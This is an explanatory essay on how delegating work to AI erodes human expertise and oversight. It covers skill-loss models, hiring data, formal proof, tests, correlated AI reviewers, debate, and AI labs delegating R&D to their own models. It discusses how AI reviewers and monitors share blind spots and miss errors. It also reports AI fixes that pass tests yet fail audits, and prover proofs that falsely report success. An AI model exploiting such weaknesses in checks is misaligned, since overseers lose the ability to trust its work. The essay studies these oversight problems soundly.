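change in expertise = δ × education^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ) − d × expertise

Here δ (delta) sets how fast people learn, and d is the rate at which expertise disappears. The number γ (gamma) sets how much theory matters compared with practice, and σ (sigma) measures how realistic the simulations are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The equation multiplies education by practice, so juniors who never practise gain no expertise however long they study.

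If γ = 0.5 and a junior's routine work falls from 100 hours a month to 25, expertise eventually falls to half its former level, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. If juniors spend the missing 75 hours on simulations that are half as useful as real work, expertise falls only to 79 per cent. The decline is slow. With no simulations and a d of 5 per cent a year, expertise would still be at 89 per cent after five years, so a firm might conclude that there was no problem.

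These values are only illustrative, and the equation treats every hour of routine work as equally instructive. A trainee probably learns more from her first ten leases than from her next hundred. If the AI system took over only the repetitive leases, she would lose less than the equation implies.

Catalini and his co-authors describe a second process, the Codifier's Curse, which affects existing experts. When the lawyer adds a missing clause to an AI draft, the system can record her correction, and a developer can use it to train the next version. The more unusual the problem she solves, the more the system learns from her. She could refuse this work, but another lawyer with similar knowledge would probably accept the fee, so she would lose money without protecting her profession.

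This process improves AI drafts, so there are fewer errors to catch. But it weakens checking if the system learns the common corrections and juniors no longer see the common mistakes that would have helped them learn to recognise rare ones. How fast this happens is unknown. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper that models a firm with junior and senior staff, treats the speed at which AI absorbs experts' knowledge as its least certain quantity.

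In Catrinescu's model of a firm, AI reduces demand for juniors until 2027. Demand then recovers because juniors with AI can do work that used to need seniors, and juniors' share of the workforce rises from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035. But juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI can't do, and there are fewer of these each year. The firm runs short of seniors in 2032. These dates depend on an assumed pace of adoption, so the model is a poor basis for planning but more useful as a warning that junior hiring could recover without the training that used to come with it. Catrinescu proposes giving juniors some of the work that AI can't do and making them answerable for the results.

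### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

People also learn from strangers. A programmer who fixes a rare fault and posts the solution online helps everyone who later meets the same fault, although she gains little herself. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens when AI gives her the solution and she no longer has to work it out.

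They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People's efforts to understand their own cases also add to general knowledge. AI advice on particular cases reduces the reward for that effort, so people contribute less. Meanwhile the world changes, and old knowledge becomes less accurate:

knowledge next year = 1 ÷ [rate of change + 1 ÷ (knowledge now + what people add)]

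Suppose the rate of change is 0.1, the stock of knowledge is 5, and people add 5 a year. The formula gives 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 5, so knowledge holds steady. If AI advice leads people to add only 2 a year, knowledge drops to 4.1 the next year. It doesn't collapse, but eventually settles at about 3.6, more than a quarter below where it started.

Knowledge collapses only if people keep reducing their effort as it shrinks. They have a reason to, because studying a particular case is less useful to someone who lacks the general knowledge to make sense of it. How sharply they cut back depends on how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, which the model represents with a number, α (alpha). When knowledge is already close to zero, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. Knowledge then dwindles away if α is below 1.25. If α is 1.2, for example, people cut their effort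 to 18 per cent, which is too little. If α is 1.5, they cut it only to half, and knowledge recovers.

When α is below that line, a community that starts with very little knowledge can lose it all even without AI. As AI becomes more accurate, communities that start with more knowledge lose it all too, and past a certain accuracy every community does. The personal advice then becomes useless as well, because of the model's assumption that advice about a particular case is no use without general knowledge. That is a strong assumption, since a driver can follow satellite navigation to the right address without knowing the city.

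Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, describes the model's remedy of a temporary ban on such AI systems while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. A milder remedy is to improve how people share what they learn, which always helps in the model.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, raise five objections:

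- The model fixes the kinds of knowledge in advance, so it can't count new skills that people develop by working with AI.
- AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins.
- Nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort when AI gives good advice.
- People made similar predictions about writing and printing, which turned out to spread knowledge.
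- Developers have no reason to make their products less accurate, and governments would struggle to agree on a limit.

The third objection is the most serious, because the collapse depends on people studying less when AI gives good advice. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, so they may keep studying however good the advice is. The Stone Center's summary partly supports this objection, since it says that AI erodes shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it where training is mandatory. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Acemoglu and his co-authors include a version in which AI adds some knowledge of its own, and they find that knowledge can still fall sharply, though not to zero.

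Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. In real communities, older people often keep teaching after their own work no longer requires them to learn, which could preserve knowledge while younger people put in less effort.

The best evidence that people are sharing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found new questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. According to Catrinescu, the site received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. But the decline began before ChatGPT, and programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats. The figures show that a public record that people may later need has almost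 stopped growing, not that programmers know less.

### What the hiring figures show

If firms were delegating junior work on a large scale, they would probably hire fewer juniors. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. In occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

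The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups, so it overstates the fall in jobs. Catrinescu reports that since November 2022, young people's employment has fallen by 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by 10 per cent in the rest. The gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. The fall was concentrated in occupations where firms use AI to replace work rather than assist it, and it came mainly through reduced hiring rather than lower pay.

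The Bank of Korea found that 94 per cent of the jobs that young South Koreans lost between June 2022 and June 2026 were in industries highly exposed to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* reports a study by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning of nearly 2,900 start-ups. Entry-level employees made up 19 per cent of staff at companies built around AI and 30 per cent at the others. After the researchers adjusted for the companies' industries and ages, about four of those 11 percentage points remained.

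Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates. US rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so timing alone can't settle the question. Higher rates could also have hurt young workers far more than older colleagues in the same occupations, because firms that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

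Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* describes two other explanations. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. That would mean AI makes a first job harder to get, but it wouldn't show that AI had replaced any junior work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed to remote work. Young people's unemployment rose in jobs that people can do from home, and one large company seemed willing to hire beginners only where it could train them in person. This fits Ide's view of how people learn, but it means firms could stop training successors for reasons unrelated to AI.

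European institutions are more doubtful. According to Catrinescu, the European Central Bank blames a cooling economy, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concluded that the role of AI language models "appears to be limited". American employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6 per cent more new graduates than the year before. The gap in the American payroll data follows age and exposure to AI so closely that it is still hard to explain without AI, but how much of it is due to AI remains uncertain.

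Hiring figures are also an early, indirect sign of a shortage of checkers. Suppose a profession takes on 100 beginners a year, who become reviewers after ten years and review for another 25, so it has 2,500 reviewers. If it cuts its intake to 80 in 2026, it will still have 2,500 reviewers in 2036. The number will then fall by 20 a year until it reaches 2,000 in 2061. If the profession waited for the shortage to appear before raising its intake, the extra beginners would need another ten years to become reviewers.

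### Tools that teach and tools that replace practice

Beginners who do get hired will probably work with AI, so what they learn will depend partly on the tool. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that would supply answers, some with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problems, and the rest without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

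| Group | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Exam scores, compared with no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The tutor seems to have prevented the harm, but it didn't help students learn more than ordinary practice did. Both AI groups looked far better than the others during practice, so the practice scores would have misled anyone who relied on them. The experiment covered a few sessions with one generation of AI, and it tested whether students could solve problems, not whether they could find errors in someone else's solutions.

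Tsipursky also describes a more encouraging study, which followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live conversations. With the system, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When it broke down, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement. Tsipursky suggests that they learned because they could edit a suggestion and see at once how the customer reacted, whereas a student who copies an answer skips the exercise. No study has compared these explanations directly.

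Professional players of the board game Go have improved since computers overtook them. In 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of professionals' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victories. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than before.

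Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that the programs recommend. But Go players have to compete without AI, so they have a strong reason to learn from it instead of relying on it. They also get a clear result at the end of every game. A trainee lawyer has these advantages only if her firm creates them, for example by having her draft a contract alone, compare it with the AI version, and explain each difference to a partner.

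### Whether lost skill can return

If people have already lost a skill, the outlook depends on how hard it is to relearn. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are pessimistic. Their model resembles the one with an individual tipping point, but they apply it to whole societies. A population has an average skill H, between 0 and 1, and delegates a share D of its tasks:

rate of change of H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

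The part before the minus sign is learning, at a rate set by α, and the part after it is forgetting, at a rate set by β (beta). Learning is very slow when skill is low. If everyone stopped delegating, a population with a skill of 0.5 would learn at a rate of 0.255α, but one with no skill would learn at only 0.01α, about 25 times more slowly. The 0.01 makes it possible for skill to recover from zero, but Park and his co-authors suggest that a society that delegated for a decade might need centuries to recover.

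This conclusion depends largely on the value 0.01, which represents how much education and training can help people with almost no skill. When the researchers raised it to 0.25, recovery took 28 units of time instead of 78. A beginner with a good teacher doesn't need centuries to become an expert, so the low value makes sense only if the teachers are gone too.

The model's link to real data is also weak. For each of four fields, the researchers estimated the forgetting rate from a single figure, so the model was bound to fit those figures. One of them was the Polish colonoscopy result, which may reflect changes in patients or attention instead of lost skill. For pilots, the researchers treated a 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill, assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. They acknowledge that the evidence doesn't yet support the sudden collapse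 their model predicts, and they call its threshold a hypothesis.

In the paper's simulations, practice preserved only part of people's skill. With a very capable AI system, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided raised their long-run skill from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper presents this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but it leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Requiring 40 per cent unaided work raised their skill to just above half of the full level.

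Research on memory offers more hope for people who once had a skill. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later relearned them. After a month, relearning a list took about a fifth less time than learning it at first, a difference he called "savings". In a 1984 study of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school or college, the psychologist Harry Bahrick found that they forgot a lot in the first few years, but that much of what remained lasted for decades.

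Ebbinghaus's result suggests that a lawyer who goes back to drafting would recover the skill faster than a trainee could learn it. The accountants who lost their software recovered theirs within about two years. But Ebbinghaus tested only himself, and remembering syllables or vocabulary is simpler than judging a contract. A trainee who has never drafted has no earlier skill to recover, so she needs a teacher, and a firm whose experts have all left may have to look for one elsewhere.

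### How Britain relearned to build submarines

In 1997 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered three nuclear-powered attack submarines, the first of the Astute class, from the electronics company GEC-Marconi. GEC had recently bought the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, which had built Britain's previous submarines. A RAND study, *Learning from Experience* (2011), traced many of the programme's later problems to the loss of expertise at both the ministry and the builder.

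Britain designed the Vanguard, its last class of submarine before Astute, in the 1980s. In the long gap between the two, orders nearly stopped, the workforce at the Barrow shipyard fell from about 13,000 to 3,000, and many experienced designers and engineers left. The yard also had to learn to design a submarine with 3D computer software, which was much harder than its managers had expected.

The ministry had once led submarine design. For Astute it gave that responsibility to the contractor and cut its own technical staff, so it had too few people who could tell whether the design was progressing as it should. By 2002 the programme was years behind schedule.

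Electric Boat, which designs and builds submarines for the US Navy, supplied the missing expertise. It sent experienced engineers and managers to help with the design software and construction, and one of its employees became the project's director at Barrow. In 2003 the ministry agreed to pay about £430 million more, and BAE Systems, which by then owned the yard, contributed £250 million. The ministry also began overseeing the work more closely, which is the opposite of what the loop's fourth claim predicts.

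The navy commissioned HMS Astute in August 2010, seven years after the new agreement and 13 years after the original order. In late 2009, the programme was 57 months late, and officials expected the first three boats to cost £3.9 billion, £1.35 billion (53 per cent) over budget. Lost expertise was only part of the cause. The ministry and GEC had also agreed a price before the design was mature, and the yard had changed owners. But the delay shows that rebuilding expertise can take years even with money, a willing ally and an urgent need.

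### What has to survive

Britain could recover because Electric Boat's engineers had stayed in practice. The number of practitioners who remain matters because each can teach only a few people at a time. Suppose each expert can train two novices every five years, and those novices then start training others. One expert becomes three after five years, nine after ten, and 27 after 15. Rebuilding a profession of 27 experts would therefore take 15 years if one expert remained, but five if nine did. If none remained, people would have to find teachers elsewhere or work out the skill from scratch.

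Records help, but they can't replace these people. Old drawings show where a designer put a valve, but they may not show that she moved it because welders couldn't reach the first position. Ide quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that no set of instructions can be complete. A law firm can make its records more useful by noting why each unusual clause is there and which errors reviewers have found in past drafts.

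The work itself also has to continue. Submarine designers with nothing to design will find other jobs, and trainees can't learn to handle surprises from finished drawings alone. A firm can keep a small amount of live work for its experts and trainees. If the law firm has one partner who still drafts sale contracts, it could have her and two trainees work together on a few unusual sales each year.

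The firm also needs to know whether it could hire a replacement if she left. If other firms still draft their own contracts, it can draw on their expertise, as Barrow drew on Electric Boat's. If they have all bought the same AI system and stopped training drafters, she may be the last person available to teach drafting.

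## Using tests and AI reviewers where people can no longer check

If the last partner who can draft a sale contract leaves, the law firm could try having machines check its contracts. This is the best reply to the loop, because if a program does the checking, the principal's skill can fade without making the checks worse or more expensive.

When people can no longer check work directly, some substitutes require more of them than others. With a formal proof, they need to understand only the statement it proves, while with a debate between AI systems, they have to weigh the arguments.

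### Formal proof

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a small program, called the kernel, can check, so people can rely on a proof before they understand it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how mathematicians used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to write formal proofs of their results. They noticed a gap in the draft argument, which had come from ChatGPT, only after Aristotle had finished. They had to translate the formal proof back into ordinary mathematics to discover that Aristotle had already repaired the gap.

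Formal proof can also expose errors that AI reviewers miss. Several AI reviews did not find gaps in the arguments of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). The gaps were discovered when the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol began rewriting the paper in Lean.

But the kernel can't check whether the statement is the one people intended. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers, along with later versions of them. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them mechanically, for example by finding numbers that made a supposed theorem false.

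Some of these faults are easy to overlook. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are counting numbers, because counting numbers can't be negative. The harmless-looking statement a − b + b = a is then false, since 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Also, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, such as a number being both above 5 and below 3, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this failure in at least three claimed proofs from the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

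Asking an AI system whether the statement is right may not help. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, found three wrong statements that had passed several rounds of the AI system's own checks. The system kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

Even experts are sometimes unsure how a problem should be stated. An early proof of Erdős Problem 728 settled one version of the question, but according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was unclear whether the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended that version. Writing a question formally can at least reveal such doubts. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes how attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 showed that the original wording needed extra conditions.

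Formal proof would do little for the law firm, because nobody has a formal definition of a contract that protects the buyer.

### Automated tests

Unlike a proof, which covers every case within its statement, a test covers only the cases somebody chose. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *SWE-Proof*, using 500 real faults from software projects. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, to fix each fault, and 85.0 per cent of its fixes passed all the hidden tests. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the official one. Only 58.2 per cent of the 500 tasks survived this search.

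Nearly a third of the fixes that had passed every test failed the audit. The paper gives the figure as 26.8 per cent because it calculates the drop as a share of all 500 tasks. Some of the differences may be harmless, since a fault report doesn't always specify how the program should behave.

A formal specification, which is a precise statement of what a program should do, can close most of this gap. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that as developers stop reviewing AI-written code, specifications become the only practical way to check it on a large scale. But somebody has to write them, and *AuXSpec* (2026) points out that this takes substantial expertise. Ma and colleagues tested whether the AI system could do it instead, using three different verification tools:

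| What the AI system had | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---:|
| The fault report only | 85.0% |
| The report, with instructions to write and use its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The report and the places in the code to change | 88.2% |
| The report and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped a lot, but one that the system wrote for itself didn't help at all. AI auditors passed only 56 per cent of the specifications that the model wrote. Most of those that failed were right about the parts of the program they covered but left out other behaviour that the fix required.

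*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) explains that if a specification is too weak, the verifier may certify a program that is wrong. Noticing that a specification is incomplete, like noticing that a legal document lacks a clause, takes someone who expects the missing part to be there.

### Independent second solutions

When nobody can write a good test, a principal can have two people or systems do the task separately and compare their answers. She needs very little skill to see that the answers differ, though she may need an expert to say which is right. Agreement is harder to interpret, because she has to know how likely the two were to make the same mistake.

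AI systems often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

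The pattern extends well beyond one country's law. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce 33 per cent. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

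A principal who wants a second solution from AI therefore gains less than she might expect by buying it from another supplier. She would probably gain more by changing the method, for example by having a person work from the original records.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads finished work and reports the errors it finds. This takes less work than producing a second solution, and it can be done for almost anything, including contracts. But a clean report means only that the reviewer found no errors, so whoever delegated the work has to know how often the reviewer misses them. In Litvak's test, the best AI system missed 29 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

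A reviewer's accuracy on one kind of work is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to choose the better of two AI responses. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one dataset but averaged 71 per cent on another.

AI reviewers also tend to overrate systems that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same wrong answer itself.

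### Why a second AI reviewer is not an independent check

A firm might hope to solve this by adding another reviewer. Suppose that two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the errors in the accounting firm's tax reports. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses a tenth of the errors that got past the first:

errors missed by both = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent

Now suppose that the second reviewer misses half of the errors that the first one missed:

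errors missed by both = 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 per cent

The second reviewer still helps, since one reviewer alone would miss 10 per cent of errors, but the pair misses five times as many as the firm expected. With 12 wrong reports a year, one would reach a client about every 20 months instead of every eight years.

The firm can't discover this by comparing the two reviewers' results. Out of 100 errors, both reviewers would catch 85, and each would catch another five that the other missed, making 95 in total. The first reviewer would have caught 85 of the second's 90, or 94 per cent. If the firm took that as the first reviewer's true catch rate, it would estimate that there had been about 95 errors in total and conclude that the reviewers had found nearly all of them. Only someone who already knew where the errors were could tell that five remained.

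Real models may overlap even more than this. Hossain and colleagues measured overlap with a correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. For the three leading models it was 0.56 on the first dataset, and the models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two reviewers with a 10 per cent miss rate and that correlation would jointly miss about 6 per cent (0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09). Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong answer. The experiment didn't identify why the models share errors.

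Adding more reviewers brings little improvement. Researchers describe the value of a panel by the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority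 views. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that, by the same measure, a panel of 32 models was still equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Choosing less similar reviewers helps more than adding similar ones. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest members of small panels with weaker models that made different mistakes, which gave the panels more independent information and made their majority votes slightly more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a limit to this approach. On their first dataset, a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models had much more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent).

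Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence". These measurements support the warning where a firm treats agreement between models as proof. AI reviewers can still be useful, since a pair that misses 5 per cent of errors is better than many human reviewers.

### Debate before a less expert judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

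*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, the false one in half the cases.

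| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after questioning one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, after a debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate helped people where a single adviser didn't, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same advantage when people judged claims about COVID-19. A single adviser tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. But 58 per cent is a modest result, because random guessing would get half of these questions right. The researchers had also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, which left plenty of room for improvement. The 507 human judgements came from five experiments, an average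 of about 100 each.

Most of the AI judges did not improve nearly as much as the human judges did. Claude Sonnet 4's results got worse, though this could be due to chance. A firm therefore can't assume that a cheap model could replace a human judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps AI judges. One model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, making the judge less likely to accept wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked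 much less for itself when there was a critic. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could check.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further argument added nothing measurable. A principal may therefore not need a full debate and could instead ask a second system for one specific objection that she can check herself. For example, if the system objects that clause 14 would let the seller's company open a bakery next door, the lawyer can read clause 14. A bare verdict that the contract is unsafe would give her much less to check.

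Other formats may suit people who can't follow an argument between experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This raised the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average compared with debate, but slightly lowered those of two stronger judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes limiting the influence of persuasive arguments by accepting a claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. If that limit is one in ten, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing three checks, provided the checks don't tend to miss the same false claims.

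### Who can tell that the reviewer is good

The accounting firm needs reports with known errors to measure what its AI reviewers miss. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, which should show how accurate each reviewer is and which mistakes the reviewers share. Kim and colleagues advise measuring accuracy separately for each combination of judge and model. A skilled person has to plant the errors or confirm the right answers.

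Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more capable than the model it assesses can reduce the number of expert-checked examples needed by at most half. If the firm needs 200 such examples to measure its tax program's accuracy without a judge, it would still need at least 100 with a judge of equal ability.

Good reviewers also need more testing than poor ones, because they miss fewer errors. Earlier, 30 or 40 planted errors were enough to tell a reviewer who catches 90 per cent from one who catches 70 per cent. To tell a pair that misses 1 per cent from a pair that misses 5 per cent, the firm would need about 180. If it allowed up to four misses, it would pass the better pair 96 per cent of the time and the worse pair about 5 per cent.

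Suppose planting each error takes 20 minutes, so a full test takes 60 hours. Testing the reviewers twice a year then takes the firm 120 hours, while checking all 600 reports by hand, at an hour each, would take 600. On these invented figures, AI reviewers cut the skilled work by four-fifths, so the reply to the loop is strong.

The firm should test again whenever the tax program, a reviewer or tax law changes, even if the last test was only a month ago. A new version of the program may make different mistakes, and a new version of a reviewer may miss different ones. A change in tax law affects both, and it also makes some of the old test reports wrong.

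The tester's own knowledge also has to stay current. If she no longer prepares reports, she may plant only the errors she remembers from years ago, and the reviewers could pass her tests while missing a step that the new law requires. Firms could share the expense if their professional association employed a few people who still do the work to write the tests. Many firms would then depend on those people, and someone would still have to decide how much ordinary work they need to do to notice when a test is out of date.

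## Supervising AI systems that write code and do research

The companies that build AI systems now delegate much of that work to the systems themselves, including building and testing the next generation. Their engineers are in the same position as the lawyer. If the engineers lose the ability to check this work, outsiders may struggle to check it for them.

### How much the laboratories delegate

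The best figures on how much of this work AI does come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the share of the company's code that its model Claude writes, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a later estimate of how much research Claude leads. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers there use AI agents.

| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
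|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% of merged code | Lines added to the company's main codebase that it can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% of AI research and development | Work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Time that agents spend running, in eight-hour days, compared with the research staff's own working time |
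| OpenAI, January–July 2026 | Over half of successful tasks | Tasks of four to eight human hours in which a person had to intervene at least once |

Both of Anthropic's figures have risen quickly. Claude wrote only a few per cent of merged code before February 2025 and led less than 1 per cent of research and development in February 2026.

The share of code credited to AI depends on what is counted. Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90 per cent or more of the company's code, but that figure includes scripts and experiments that never reach the main codebase. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the claim. The 80 per cent figure is narrower, but it still counts lines of code, and more lines don't necessarily make a better program.

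OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have kept formal authority. Whether they also have real authority depends on how much they know about the work they approve.

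None of these figures measures whether people understand the work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that a person can supervise and approve work that Claude leads without understanding it. They found no leading laboratory that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

The number of times people intervene is as ambiguous a measure as the number of errors that the accounting firm's reviewer finds. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year, and concludes that Claude has improved. That is probably true, since Claude has also improved on outside tests, but weaker checking would also reduce the number of interventions.

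### Whether the engineers are losing practice

Some engineers almost certainly practise coding less now. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, publishing the results as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Respondents preferred to delegate tasks they could easily check. Some worried about what the company called a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. A few did some tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

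The engineers surveyed had noticed that delegating work can erode the ability to check it, but nobody tested whether their own skills had faded. Shen and Tamkin's trial studied people learning something new, so its results may not apply to most laboratory engineers, who learned to code before AI coding tools existed.

Later accounts are more worrying, though they come from individuals. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by AI models. He said he barely looked at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Both could be describing work they haven't followed closely rather than a skill they have lost, and a few hours of reading might fix that. But someone who never does that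 reading eventually gets out of practice at it.

People may also be learning less from each other. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main internal support channels, and that one team stopped holding help sessions as attendance fell. The company treats this as a sign that agents are good at solving technical problems, and it may well be right. But a junior researcher who asks an agent for help doesn't hear how an experienced colleague would have found the fault. If Ide is right about how expertise spreads, junior researchers could get less training even if the laboratories cut no junior jobs.

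### A company that doubled its output

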